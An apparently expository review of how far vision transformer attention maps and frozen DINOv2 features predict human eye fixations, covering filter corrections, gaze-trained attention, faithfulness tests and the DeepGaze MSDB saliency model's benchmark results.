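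Photographers may contribute too, because they tend to put their subjects in the middle, and DINO's cropping favours that part of the picture. Any rectangular crop that covers more than half of a photograph must be more than half as wide and more than half as high as the original, so it always contains the central point, though it can easily miss a corner. Most of DINO's global crops are this large, so they most reliably share the subject in the middle, and the loss rewards features that the crops have in common. This would help to explain why DINO differs from supervised training on the same photographs. Sunagad and colleagues' experiments with crops are consistent with this explanation, but there is no direct test for gaze. One could train DINO on frames from a camera that nobody aims, such as one fixed to a moving vehicle, and see whether the face heads still appear.

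*Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) describes an agent that learns where to fixate by reinforcement, without training on human gaze. The agent sees an image sharply only around the places it has fixated, and sees the rest with a blur calibrated to human vision. After each fixation, a vision-language model describes the partly blurred image. The agent's reward depends on how closely this description matches a description of the sharp image.

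The researchers compared the agent's first four fixations with those of 50 people on 147 new photographs. Both the agent and the viewers fixated mostly on people, text and objects that matter for understanding the scene. Agents trained to classify the scene or to find its smallest object matched the viewers less well, as did agents with much stronger or much weaker blur. DeepGaze, which is trained on human fixations, scored higher than the agent on AUC and correlation. The agent also fixated on people less often than the viewers did, whereas DINO's face heads attend to them more than viewers do.

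If this account is right, human gaze reflects a need to understand scenes with eyes that see detail in only one place at a time. DINO receives every patch at the same resolution, so any resemblance between its attention and human gaze would come from both favoring informative places. The agent's result is limited as an explanation, because its reward depends on a language model trained on human-written text, so the training signal already includes human ideas about what matters in a scene.

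Text could help distinguish these explanations. People and the foveated agent both often look at text, which requires sharp vision to read. Nothing obvious in DINO's ImageNet training would make it favour a small sign. If its face heads don't attend to text that people read, the resemblance is more likely to come from the faces and framing in its training images than from a general tendency to pick out informative places.

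The strongest evidence so far that the training recipe matters is the comparison between DINO and supervised training, which held the images and architecture fixed. It is still unclear which part of the recipe matters, because DINO differs from supervised training in its crops, teacher, loss and number of categories.

### Using DINOv2 in place of an eye tracker

Some researchers already assume in their work that attention maps resemble human fixation patterns. A retinal implant has few electrodes, so it can transmit only a small part of a scene in any detail. A 2024 simulation of these implants uses the patches that DINOv2 marks as most salient in place of the wearer's fixations.

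This assumes that Yamamoto and colleagues' result for the original DINO holds for DINOv2, even though the brightest patch in its larger models' attention maps can fall on an empty wall. It also assumes that the result extends from films of people to whatever the wearer is facing, such as a kitchen or a road crossing. The most doubtful assumption is that the wearer has no particular goal. When the wearer is looking for a door handle, the attention map may well be brightest on a face across the room.

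Good recognition scores in a simulation wouldn't confirm these assumptions, because patches can be useful to a network even if a person wouldn't look at them, as Dallain and colleagues' experiment suggests. Running the same simulation with recorded fixations on the same images would show how much the substitution changes the results.

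## Training a small correction on attention maps, or training attention toward gaze

Gaze recordings can improve an attention map in two ways. The first is to train a few filters that turn the network's attention maps into a fixation map, which leaves the network unchanged. The second is to train the network until its attention moves towards the places people look. This changes the network, so the new map may or may not explain the network's output better than the old one did.

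### A few filters over frozen maps

Djilali, McGuinness and O'Connor (2023), in *Vision Transformers are Inherently Saliency Learners*, found that smoothing a pretrained network's attention maps with a small number of convolutional filters gives reasonable fixation maps. A convolutional filter replaces each value in a grid with a weighted sum of the values around it, using the same weights everywhere. For example, a single 3 × 3 filter over the maps *M<sub>h</sub>* of six heads computes

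$$\hat F(r,c) = b + \sum_{h=0}^{5}\sum_{i=-1}^{1}\sum_{k=-1}^{1} w_{h,i,k}\,M_h(r+i,\,c+k)$$

This filter has only 55 numbers to learn. It can give more weight to a head that attends to faces than to one that attends to walls, and it can blur the result to match the measured fixation map. It can't pick out a place that no head attends to. It has no term for position, but it can still produce a weak centre bias if the program pads the grid with zeros. A corner patch then has four real values in its window instead of nine, so a filter that blurs evenly darkens the corners.

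Djilali and colleagues scored the maps of four DINO networks on SALICON's validation images and on MIT300, before and after the correction:

| Raw → corrected | SALICON, CC | SALICON, NSS | SALICON, sAUC | MIT300, CC | MIT300, NSS | MIT300, sAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 0.80 → 0.84 | 2.20 → 2.42 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.70 → 0.76 | 2.08 → 2.39 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| ViT-S/8 | 0.71 → 0.80 | 1.86 → 2.13 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.65 → 0.72 | 1.78 → 2.02 | 0.69 → 0.72 |
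| ViT-B/16 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 2.24 → 2.41 | 0.71 → 0.74 | 0.71 → 0.76 | 2.06 → 2.38 | 0.72 → 0.74 |
| ViT-B/8 | 0.77 → 0.82 | 2.01 → 2.23 | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.67 → 0.75 | 2.01 → 2.31 | 0.71 → 0.74 |

The correction helps every network on both datasets, and network size makes little difference. The filters could not have been fitted to MIT300's fixations, which are kept secret, so the gains there suggest that the correction also works for new images and viewers.

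The raw maps have a shuffled AUC well above the 0.5 that a centre bias alone would get, so they contain information about individual images. For ViT-S/16 on SALICON, the correction adds only 0.01 to this score, while KL divergence falls from 0.60 to 0.41. Since shuffled AUC ignores contrast and doesn't reward a centre bias, most of the SALICON gain probably comes from changes in contrast, centre bias or blur rather than from finding places that the raw map missed. The ranking of locations improved more on MIT300 than on SALICON.

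### Why smaller patches score worse

ViT-S/8 has four times as many patches as ViT-S/16 but scores lower. Djilali and colleagues suggest that the extra patches make the map overestimate saliency. If this only means that the values add up to more, it can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying a map by a constant doesn't change CC, NSS or shuffled AUC, so the difference must lie in how the values are distributed across the map.

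One likely cause is that the finer map has sharper edges and more variation between neighbouring patches, while a measured fixation map is smooth. If so, the filters should help ViT-S/8 more, and on SALICON they do, cutting its CC deficit from 0.09 to 0.04. On MIT300 the deficit only shrinks from 0.05 to 0.04, so the lack of blur may not be the only cause. A filter of fixed size also blurs less on a finer grid, since 3 × 3 patches cover 48 × 48 pixels with ViT-S/16 but 24 × 24 with ViT-S/8. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of the finer map before scoring would show how much of the gap comes from resolution alone.

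### How far to trust the scores

The raw scores are surprisingly high. A DINO map with no gaze training gets a CC of 0.70 on MIT300, close to the 0.73 that DeepGaze II's unblurred density got on MIT1003, though the datasets differ. This makes it important to know how much the "raw" maps were processed. The paper's supplement shows individual last-layer heads for the class token, but it doesn't specify how the heads were combined for scoring or whether the maps were blurred first.

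The SALICON numbers raise another question. Other models have a higher CC on SALICON but an NSS below 2.42, and the two measures should normally rise together. If fixations follow the measured map *q*, the expected NSS of a map *s* is

$$\sum_j q_j\,\frac{s_j-\mu_s}{\sigma_s} = \mathrm{CC}\cdot\frac{\sigma_q}{\mu_q}$$

The last factor depends only on the measured map, so dividing NSS by CC should give roughly the same number for every model scored on the same data, although a sharper prediction can raise NSS while lowering CC. The ratio is 2.9 for the corrected ViT-S/16 and 1.3 for a ResNet-50 that another researcher scored on the SALICON validation set in 2026. A wider blur of the measured map explains at least part of that difference, but SALICON's fixations also have more than one release, and the supplement doesn't specify which one was used.

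The published scores are not enough to settle either question. Djilali's PhD thesis, *Saliency modelling for 2D and 360° visual data* (2024), covers the same analysis and is the obvious place to look for the missing details. Without those details, the comparison between raw and corrected maps is more useful than the comparison with other papers' models. The raw ViT-S/8 map's SIM of 0.68 on MIT300 is also probably a misprint, because it is the best SIM of any map there, yet the same map is the worst raw map on the other four measures.

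Someone repeating the experiment should include the earlier layers where Yamamoto and colleagues found the heads closest to human gaze. A 3 × 3 filter that takes all 72 attention maps of ViT-S/16 as input has only 649 parameters.

### Training the attention itself

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, changed the network instead. The network was Google's ViT-B/16, which was trained on labelled images, so the results don't directly concern DINO. Knights trained a copy on the 10,000 training images in SALICON, a dataset that uses mouse movements as a proxy for fixations. Only the self-attention layers were updated, which hold about a third of the network's 86 million parameters. The patch embedding, two-layer networks and classifier stayed fixed.

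The loss has two equally weighted parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| z_0^{\text{student}} - z_0^{\text{teacher}} \right\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}, \qquad \lambda = 1$$

The first term penalises any change in the final class token from that of the original network, averaged over the vector's entries. The KL term measures the divergence between the recorded fixation map and the student's attention rollout. Rollout consists of averages and matrix products, so gradients can pass through it to the attention weights of every layer.

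As a control, Knights trained another copy with the fixation maps shuffled, so that each photograph had a different photograph's map. The shuffled maps still show the viewers' general preference for the centre, so if the network trained on the correct maps matches gaze better than the control, it must have learned something about the content of the images.

On the 5,000 validation images, the trained network beat both the original and the control on all five measures (CC, NSS, AUC, KL and SIM). Its CC was higher than the original's on every image. The gain tended to be larger on images where viewers disagreed more about where to look, with a correlation of −0.55 between gain and agreement. Knights attributes this to images with an obvious target leaving less room for improvement. Alternatively, viewers who disagree may produce a broad map, which a general preference for the centre already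 fits fairly well.

### How human did the attention become?

Knights also tested three tendencies of human gaze: people look more at living things than at other objects, look more at small objects than at large ones (per unit of area), and concentrate their gaze on few places. Entropy measures this concentration and is lower for a more concentrated map.

| | People | Original network | Shuffled control | Trained network |
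|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention density, living minus non-living | +0.077 | +0.021 | +0.025 | +0.029 |
| Attention density, small minus large objects | +0.030 | −0.007 | −0.0004 | +0.009 |
| Entropy, bits | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 |

All three measures moved toward the human values, but not far. Training closed about 14% of the gap between the original network and people for living things, 43% for small objects and 10% for entropy. The shuffled control closed half as much of the gap for living things. A map spread evenly over the whole image would have an entropy of 15.61 bits. The original network's maps have the same entropy as an even spread over 87% of the image, compared with 85% for the trained network's maps and 65% for the human maps.

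Training mostly moved the network's attention from the background to objects, both living and non-living. The density of attention on living things rose from 0.33 to 0.36, and the density on non-living objects rose from 0.30 to 0.33. Some of the statistics make the change look bigger, such as the large effect Knights reports when comparing the trained network's attention to living things with the original's.

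A network trained to copy gaze maps should pick up whatever preferences those maps contain. Knights considers this objection but is wrong that copying can't explain why the preference for large objects reversed rather than just weakened. The training target has a preference of +0.030 and the network began at −0.007, so any network that gets far enough towards the target has to cross zero.

### What happened to accuracy

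Classification accuracy stayed the same. Knights calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the results are if the two networks are equally accurate than if they differ. The factor was 222 on ImageNet, 243 on a version of ImageNet with added distortions such as fog and noise, and 89 on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

This is strong evidence that the training did not reduce accuracy, but the loss was designed to preserve it. Half of the loss penalises changes to the final class token, the classifier's only input. The result shows that attention rollout can change while the class token stays nearly the same.

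Knights then tried a similar procedure on a ResNet-50, using Grad-CAM in place of rollout. CC fell from 0.39 to 0.11 and ImageNet accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights concludes that a vision transformer's separate attention layers make this kind of training possible. But KL divergence, which the training was supposed to reduce, rose from 0.90 to 1.86, so the training may have failed for technical reasons. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, successfully trained Grad-CAM maps towards object masks. With a ResNet-18 that classifies pet breeds, overlap with the masks reached 67.1% and accuracy rose from 73.9% to 78.2%.

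### Gaze training in vision-language models and robots

Most other recent work trains attention on gaze to improve performance on another task, not to predict fixations. *Gaze-VLM* (Pani and Yang, 2025) used first-person videos from people wearing eye trackers to train models that describe what the wearer is doing or will do next. The gaze loss acts on an attention block added after the image encoder, so it doesn't use the encoder's own attention maps. The trained models don't need gaze data. Training with gaze raised scores for similarity to reference descriptions by up to 11% for future events and about 7% for current ones.

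*Gaze-VLM* minimises KL(attention ‖ gaze), while *GazeAct* (2026), which trains robot controllers, minimises KL(gaze ‖ attention). Suppose people divide their gaze between two faces, giving four patches the shares 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01. If the attention is 0.97 on one face and 0.01 on each other patch, the first divergence is 0.90 bits and the second is 2.27. If the attention is spread evenly, they are 1.84 and 0.86. The order in *GazeAct* suits a fixation predictor better, because it gives a higher loss for missing a place where people look than for spreading attention too widely.

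*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that training attention toward gaze raised the share of human gaze falling within the model's ten most attended patches from 19% to 51%.

It is less clear whether moving attention toward gaze changes what a model does. *Gaze Prompts* (2026) compares a robot controller trained with a gaze loss to one that sees a predicted gaze point as a crosshair drawn on the camera image. On one task, the gaze-loss version succeeded in 60% of attempts and the crosshair version in 72%. Removing the crosshair at test time lowered the crosshair version's success rate to 58%. With 50 attempts, the drop from 36 successes to 29 could be chance. If it is real, seeing the crosshair helped directly, and training with it helped no more than the gaze loss did.

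A classifier can also take gaze as extra input. *Gaze-Guided Learning* (2025) combines recorded gaze with the features of a pretrained vision transformer and reports a peak accuracy of about 84%, compared with 81% for ordinary fine-tuning. The gain may come from the information in the gaze, so it isn't evidence of better attention.

*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) measures both gaze alignment, in bits per fixation, and accuracy on six tests of chart reading, counting and visual search. Having both makes it easier to see whether performance changes with alignment, but neither measures faithfulness.

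### A better explanation or a more convincing picture?

Training can make an attention map look right without making it faithful. The clearest example for text is *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), which describes models trained to put little attention on certain forbidden words. The models still relied on those words, and people found the resulting maps believable.

Training attention can make a map misleading even if nobody intends it. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), people compared the maps of a text model with and without attention training. They preferred the trained map in 34.7% of about 700 judgements and the untrained one in 18.0%, and the rest were draws. But on the same dataset, checking words in order of trained attention took longer to find the most influential word than checking them in random order.

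The same could happen in Knights' network because the training also changed the value vectors. Suppose a patch on a face has an attention weight of 0.1 and a projected value vector of length 3, so it contributes a vector of length 0.3 to the class token. If training raises the weight to 0.3 and shortens the value vector to length 1, the patch becomes three times as bright in the map but contributes the same vector. The loss rewards this combination because it trains the map to change and the class token to stay the same. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights can produce the same output in text models, so unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that the new map is faithful.

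Alternatively, the network may really have come to depend more on the places people look at, and reached the same answers from different evidence. Knights measured alignment and accuracy but not faithfulness, so the experiment doesn't distinguish the two cases. The difference matters most when the model is wrong. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a dog walker "park" because of the trees. If training moves the map's bright spot to the dog's face while the output still depends on the trees, the map hides the cause of the mistake.

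Hundal and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing and restoring pixels in the order given by each model's Grad-CAM map. They compared training on object masks with training on rougher regions derived from CLIP. With masks, the area under the removal curve was 39% lower and the area under the insertion curve was 35.3% higher, which both indicate a more faithful map. Grad-CAM depends on the gradient of the class score, so training the map also trains how that score responds to the image features, which training raw attention or rollout doesn't do directly.

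Even so, the networks and their maps changed together. A map shaped like the object could do well in a removal test on almost any classifier, because objects usually contain most of the evidence. Removing the same region from every network would avoid this problem. *ChartGaze* (2025) comes closer to such a test with a model that answers questions about charts. After gaze training, the model's accuracy was 67.9%. It fell to 60.8% when the areas people had looked at were blurred and to 59.9% when they were masked, so those areas matter for answering the questions. Crediting the gaze training would require showing that the drop is larger than in the same model without that training, and larger than when areas of equal size elsewhere are blurred or masked.

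For Knights' networks, the deciding test could go like this:

1. On each photograph, remove the fifth of the patches that people fixated most, using the same patches for the original network, the shuffled control and the trained network. Record how far the score of each network's original prediction falls.
2. Repeat with the same number of patches that people rarely fixated, matched for distance from the centre. If gaze training made the network depend more on the places people look at, the difference between the two drops should be largest for the trained network.
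3. Run a deletion test on the trained network twice, ranking the patches once by its new map and once by the original network's map of the same photograph.

If the first two steps show a shift towards fixated places, and the new map predicts the trained network's behaviour better than the old map, then training made the network rely on more human-like evidence and the new map reflects this. If the old map predicts the behaviour just as well, training only made the map look more convincing.

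## Predicting fixations from frozen DINOv2 features

In May 2026, the most accurate model on all three test sets of the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark used a small trained readout to turn patch tokens from a frozen DINOv2 into a fixation density. It did not use DINOv2's attention maps. Kümmerer and colleagues described the model in their 2025 paper on dataset bias, which tested five eye-tracking datasets. *Raising the Ceiling* (Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer, 2026) calls it DeepGaze MSDB.

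### Why features can predict more than attention weights

An attention head gives each patch one number, so the 12 heads in a layer of ViT-B give it 12. The patch token itself holds 768 numbers, and the attention weight is a simple function of them. If *z<sub>j</sub>* is the token of patch *j* after the layer's normalisation and *q*<sub>0</sub> is the class token's query, then

$$\log A_{0j} = w \cdot z_j + \text{constant}, \qquad w = \frac{W_K\,q_0}{\sqrt{D_h}}$$

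The constant is the same for every patch, so each head is already a linear readout of the features. However, DINO learned the weights *w* of this readout without any gaze data. Dallain and colleagues similarly contrast DINO, whose attention passes on information from the most informative tokens wherever they are, with a network trained on smooth maps of human fixations.

A readout trained on fixations learns its own *w*. If a head gives a patch on a face and a patch on a coat the same weight, no rescaling of that head's map can separate them. But their tokens differ in hundreds of other numbers, and a readout can learn which combinations of those numbers predict fixations. With more than one layer, it can also combine them nonlinearly. One advantage of attention is that *q*<sub>0</sub> changes from image to image, while the weights of a trained readout stay fixed.

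The benchmark results fit this argument. On MIT300, Djilali and colleagues' best filters over DINO's attention maps reached a correlation (CC) of 0.76 and an NSS of 2.39, whereas DeepGaze MSDB reaches 0.88 and 2.74. But DeepGaze MSDB also uses more gaze data, a second network and an explicit centre bias, so the comparison doesn't show how much the features alone contribute. A fair test would train the same readout on the attention maps and on the features.

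### Why not train the whole network on fixations?

The training parts of the five datasets that Kümmerer and colleagues combined contain about 11,000 images, less than a hundredth as many as ImageNet. That is too few to fit ViT-B's 86 million parameters.

Linardos, Kümmerer and colleagues (2021) note in *DeepGaze IIE* that fixations are slow and expensive to collect, and that data augmentation, the usual way to enlarge a small dataset, works badly for them. A classifier can be trained on cropped and distorted copies of each photograph because a cropped photograph of a dog still shows a dog. But the same changes can alter where people look, so the fixations recorded on the original may be wrong for the copy.

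Recording more viewers on the same images wouldn't solve the problem either. *DeepGaze II* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2016) reports that the first DeepGaze model had shown overfitting to particular images to be a much larger problem than overfitting to particular viewers. A network trained on thousands of fixations on only a few hundred faces can overfit to those faces.

### DeepGaze I, II and IIE

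In *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014), Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge estimated that the best models of the time captured only a third of the explainable information about where people look. Explainable information is the improvement over the centre bias when gaze is predicted from other viewers' fixations on the same image. Later that year, Kümmerer, Theis and Bethge's *Deep Gaze I* raised the share to 56% with a linear readout of features from AlexNet, a network trained to classify ImageNet. eDN, a deep network trained directly on fixations, reached 34%. DeepGaze II replaced AlexNet with VGG-19, a better classifier, and the linear readout with a small network, and reached 87%. It kept VGG-19 frozen, yet scored slightly higher on MIT300 than competing models that had retrained VGG-19 on gaze data. For DeepGaze IIE, Linardos and colleagues put the same readout on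 a range of ImageNet networks. Better classifiers gave better gaze predictions, but only up to a point. Averaging the predictions of several networks helped more, raising the share from 78% for DeepGaze II to 93%. The earlier 87% for DeepGaze II covers only 463 of MIT1003's images, which may be why it differs from the 78%. On COCO-Freeview, the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark lists DeepGaze I, II and IIE at 0.225, 0.664 and 0.860 bits per fixation over the centre bias.

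### The recipe for DeepGaze MSDB

The model keeps the general design of its predecessors and changes the networks, the image scales and the treatment of differences between datasets. It processes an image as follows:

1. Make ten copies of the image at different sizes. Five have a longer side of 128, 256, 512, 768 or 1,024 pixels. The other five have 5, 10, 17.5, 24 or 30 pixels per degree of the viewer's visual field.
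2. Run every copy through two frozen networks, DINOv2's ViT-B/14 and the convolutional version of CLIP called ResNet50x64. Keep the patch tokens after DINOv2's blocks 6 and 10, arranged in their original grid, and one late layer of CLIP.
3. Resize all the resulting grids to an eighth of the original image's resolution. DINOv2 supplies 768 channels from each block and CLIP supplies 1,024, which makes 2,560 channels per location.
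4. Average the ten copies, with weights that add up to 1.
5. Apply the readout, five layers of 1 × 1 convolutions with 8, 16, 1, 128 and 1 output channels. The result is a priority map *S*, with one number per location.
6. Multiply *S* by a constant *p*, blur it with a Gaussian *G<sub>σ</sub>*, add the logarithm of the centre bias with weight β, and turn the sum into probabilities:

$$\hat p(x \mid I) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(G_\sigma * (p\,S) + \beta \log p_{\mathrm{cb}}(x)\big)$$

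Step 1 uses one set of sizes in pixels and another in degrees of the viewer's visual field. If people view the same photograph on a phone and on a cinema screen, the five copies sized in pixels are identical, but those sized in degrees differ. The first set can therefore show that a face fills half the picture, and the second that it fills ten degrees of the visual field. Using the second set requires knowing how large the image appeared, which depends on the screen and the viewing distance. DINOv2 divides the smallest copy, at 128 pixels, into only about nine patches across, and the largest into about 73.

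Averaging the copies keeps the readout small. Stacking them would give 25,600 channels and more than 200,000 weights in the first layer alone.

A 1 × 1 convolution applies the same small network at every location, without using information from neighbouring locations. As Linardos and colleagues point out, such a readout can't learn new spatial features and can only combine those it receives. This makes it a good way to test what a frozen network's features contain. A larger readout might predict better, but it would be harder to tell whether the features were responsible.

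The readout has 26,460 parameters, which follow from the layer widths. Each layer has one weight for every pair of input and output channels and one bias per output. A layer norm precedes it, with a scale and a shift for every input channel:

| Layer | Channels in → out | Weights | Biases | Layer norm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,560 → 8 | 20,480 | 8 | 5,120 | 25,608 |
| 2 | 8 → 16 | 128 | 16 | 16 | 160 |
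| 3 | 16 → 1 | 16 | 1 | 32 | 49 |
| 4 | 1 → 128 | 128 | 128 | 2 | 258 |
| 5 | 128 → 1 | 128 | 1 | 256 | 385 |
| All | | 20,880 | 154 | 5,426 | 26,460 |

The first layer has nearly 97% of the parameters. The third layer reduces every location to a single number, so the last two layers only learn a curve that converts this number into a priority. With only one channel, layer norm has to normalise over locations as well as channels. Many implementations instead subtract the average over the channels at each location, which here would give zero everywhere, and the model would predict the centre bias for every image.

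Training maximises the log-likelihood of the recorded fixations. The readout first trains on SALICON's mouse data, using only the 1,024-pixel copy to save time, and then on eye movements with all ten copies. Kümmerer and colleagues report training times of 6 to 24 hours for one dataset and three to four days for all five, on A100 graphics cards. Running two large networks ten times per image probably takes most of that time. In their tests, using fewer copies reduced performance by only a few per cent, as long as the large ones were kept. It is therefore sensible to start with one or two large copies.

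### Which DINOv2 layers to use

Blocks 6 and 10 are the seventh and eleventh of ViT-B's twelve blocks, because the code counts from zero. Kümmerer and colleagues found them by a random search on MIT1003 that also covered the CLIP layers. In that search, a convolutional network worked better for CLIP and a vision transformer for DINOv2.

Linardos and colleagues' experiments with convolutional networks suggest that using several layers matters, but that a long search for the best set is probably unnecessary. A single layer consistently did much worse than three or four layers from the later part of a network. Among the five best combinations, however, the differences were no larger than those between training runs that differed only in their random starting values. The search would also have to be repeated for a model of a different depth, because block numbers don't carry over.

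Using a middle and a late block fits the findings on attention maps. Walmer and colleagues found that overlap with objects levels off in the first half of the network, and Yamamoto and colleagues found that the heads closest to human gaze lie a few layers before the end. Both results are reasons not to use only the final layer by default, though neither shows that the same holds for features. Other designs space the layers evenly, such as *OpenVAM* (Hooshanfar, Kazerouni and colleagues, 2026), which uses layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 of a DINOv3 encoder but trains the encoder instead of freezing it.

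The base-size DINOv2 also lacks the high-norm outlier tokens that Darcet and colleagues found in the larger models, so the readout gets few tokens that describe the wrong part of the image.

### What goes wrong on a new dataset

A model that predicts fixations well on one dataset can do badly on another, even when both consist of ordinary photographs. Kümmerer and colleagues measured this with MIT1003, CAT2000, COCO-Freeview, DAEMONS and FIGRIM, whose viewers had to spot repeated images. (They kept only the first viewing of each image.) Averaged over the five datasets, the information gain was:

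| Training data | Bits per fixation |
|---|---|
| One other dataset | about 0.58 |
| The four other datasets | 0.772 |
| The four others, with the dataset parameters then adapted | 0.972 |
| All five datasets | 1.034 |

A model trained on one other dataset loses more than 40% of the information gain it would get from training on all five, as calculated from the percentages in the paper. Even with more varied training data from four other datasets, 58% of that loss persists. The remaining loss must come from something the model doesn't learn from more images of other kinds.

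Kümmerer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to differences between the experiments. Their model accounts for these differences with fewer than 20 dataset-specific parameters: the ten scale weights, the priority scaling *p*, the blur σ, the centre bias weight β, and two to five numbers for the centre bias. Adapting only these parameters, with the readout unchanged, closes 76% of the gap.

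The priority scaling *p* sets how strongly people prefer the most attractive places. Suppose the readout scores a face 2 units higher than a house. Ignoring the blur and the centre bias, the face is then *e*<sup>2</sup> ≈ 7 times as likely to attract a fixation when *p* is 1, 13 times when *p* is 1.3, and 5 times when *p* is 0.8. The best value of *p* depends partly on how long people viewed the image.

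The parameter *p* also addresses overconfidence, a problem in the earlier models. Linardos and colleagues divided each predicted density into regions that should receive equal numbers of fixations and counted how many actually fell in each. On new datasets, most models with a single backbone were badly overconfident: the regions they rated most likely to be fixated received fewer fixations than predicted. DeepGaze IIE reduced this overconfidence by averaging several models. Lowering *p* flattens the prediction directly, but choosing how far to lower it requires some fixations from the new dataset.

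The centre bias weight β is well below 1 on all five datasets, roughly between 0.5 and 0.7. The readout already predicts fixations on the interesting things that photographers put in the middle, so adding the full centre bias would count those fixations twice.

On average, the centre bias and the scale weights contribute most to the improvement, about equally, and the priority scaling adds a little. The other parameters matter only for particular datasets. For example, adapting the blur helps on DAEMONS and FIGRIM but does little elsewhere. Using another dataset's parameters can make predictions much worse. When Kümmerer and colleagues took the model trained on all five datasets and tested it on DAEMONS with FIGRIM's parameters, its information gain fell from 1.26 to 0.46 bits, although the features and the readout stayed the same.

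The model takes slightly more from a new dataset than its small number of parameters suggests, because its centre bias is normally a blurred map of all the training fixations, which don't count as parameters. When there are few images, Kümmerer and colleagues mix this map with a Gaussian and a uniform distribution to make it more stable.

### How many images adaptation takes

Adaptation with 5 to 10 images from the new dataset beats using the average parameters of the other datasets, and adaptation with about 50 comes close to the result with the full training set. At MIT1003's 15 viewers and 3 seconds per image, 50 images take less than 40 minutes of total viewing, which almost any laboratory with an eye tracker could collect. The experiment didn't reduce the number of viewers, though, so it doesn't show that 50 images with two viewers each would be enough.

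The model can perform poorly when its parameters are not adapted to the dataset. With averaged parameters, it gets only 0.538 bits on DAEMONS, compared with 1.006 for DeepGaze IIE, and this one dataset puts it behind the older model on the five-dataset average (0.746 to 0.831). The comparison favors DeepGaze IIE, because Kümmerer and colleagues ran every older model at the best resolution for each dataset, which is itself a form of adaptation. Resolution matters a great deal on DAEMONS. A version trained without any dataset parameters also did slightly better on average (0.772) than the version with averaged ones, so the parameters are useful only when they are set for the dataset at hand.

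Kümmerer and colleagues also tested three datasets outside the original five. On SALICON, a version of the model not trained on that dataset had a gain of −0.03 bits before adaptation and 0.26 after, compared with 0.31 when trained on SALICON. On the Toronto dataset of 120 photographs, the model scored 1.080 before adaptation and 1.092 after, compared with 1.004 for DeepGaze IIE. The most striking result was on the Kienzle dataset of 200 random crops from greyscale natural scenes, where the gain rose from 0.662 for DeepGaze IIE to 1.499 without adaptation. But the published CC and KL scores for this dataset match those for Toronto to three decimals, both before and after adaptation. Somebody probably copied numbers from one table into the other, so the Kienzle result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

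### Results on the public benchmark

On the secret test fixations of the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark, the information gains in bits per fixation are:

| | MIT300 | CAT2000 | COCO-Freeview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGaze IIE | 1.071 | 0.189 | 0.860 |
| DeepGaze MSDB, average parameters | 1.198 | 0.203 | 0.947 |
| DeepGaze MSDB, adapted | 1.236 | 0.433 | 1.011 |
| DeepGaze MSDB, trained on all five datasets | 1.246 | 0.493 | 1.073 |
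| Inter-observer consistency, 2025 estimate | 1.324 | 0.473 | 0.867 |
| Inter-observer consistency, 2026 estimate | 1.45 | 0.59 | 1.14 |

The rows with average and adapted parameters use a readout trained only on the four datasets unrelated to the test set. On MIT300, even the version with average parameters beats DeepGaze IIE, which was trained on MIT1003, MIT300's companion dataset. This is good evidence that the new model learned something general about gaze. On CAT2000, the version with average parameters is barely ahead of DeepGaze IIE, so most of the improvement comes from adaptation.

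By the 2025 estimate, DeepGaze MSDB closed 69% of the gap between DeepGaze IIE and inter-observer consistency on MIT300, and it exceeded inter-observer consistency on the other two datasets. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a model can exceed inter-observer consistency only because the estimate is too low. The old method blurs every fixation by the same amount, while theirs uses a narrower blur where fixations are dense and a wider one where they are sparse. Their method still mixes in the centre bias and a uniform map, adds DeepGaze MSDB's own prediction, and fits everything separately for each image. By their estimate, DeepGaze MSDB has closed only about half of the gap on MIT300.

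Agrawal and colleagues argue that including the model in its own ceiling is not circular, because the model never trains on the image in question and so contributes only general knowledge about what people look at, and the estimate still has to predict a viewer whose fixations the blurred map leaves out. This is a good defence of the method, but including the model changes what the ceiling means. The fit can give the model all the weight if the mixture does no better, so the ceiling will almost never fall below the model's score. The distance between the two is still informative, because it measures how much other viewers' fixations on the same image add to the model's prediction. With Agrawal and colleagues' own scores for the model (1.26, 0.52 and 1.07), the distance is 0.19 bits on MIT300 and 0.07 on each of the other two datasets. These figures are probably slightly too high, because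 the method fits each image's mixture to the same score that it then reports.

DeepGaze MSDB, which uses frozen features, also scored higher than OpenVAM, a newer model with a trained encoder, on the Toronto photographs, which neither model trained on. DeepGaze MSDB had an NSS of 2.63 without adaptation, compared with 2.25 for the larger of the two OpenVAM versions that Hooshanfar and colleagues tested. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, since OpenVAM works at 256 × 256 pixels and submits the same map for every measure.

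### How much of the gain is owed to DINOv2?

CLIP and DINOv2 together account for at most about a third of the new model's improvement over DeepGaze IIE. Kümmerer and colleagues turned DeepGaze IIE into the new model one change at a time and measured the information gain on the five datasets combined. About half of the total improvement came from training the old model on all five datasets instead of on MIT1003 alone. The other half came from three changes to the architecture: replacing the ensemble of ImageNet networks with CLIP and DINOv2, adding the scales, and adding the dataset parameters. The largest of the three accounts for 64% of that half, or about a third of the total.

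The half that came from data probably depends less on the number of images than on their coming from the right datasets. Separate models for each dataset, each trained on a fraction of the images, averaged 1.034 bits, the same as the joint model. But the joint model did better on the images where the separate models did worst, so the extra variety helped somewhat.

Kümmerer and colleagues repeated their main experiment with seven choices of backbone, including CLIP alone, DINOv2 alone and the two together, to test whether the gap between datasets depends on the backbone. The gap appeared with all seven, and adaptation helped in each case. They published the scores only as a bar chart, so DINOv2's contribution cannot be calculated exactly.

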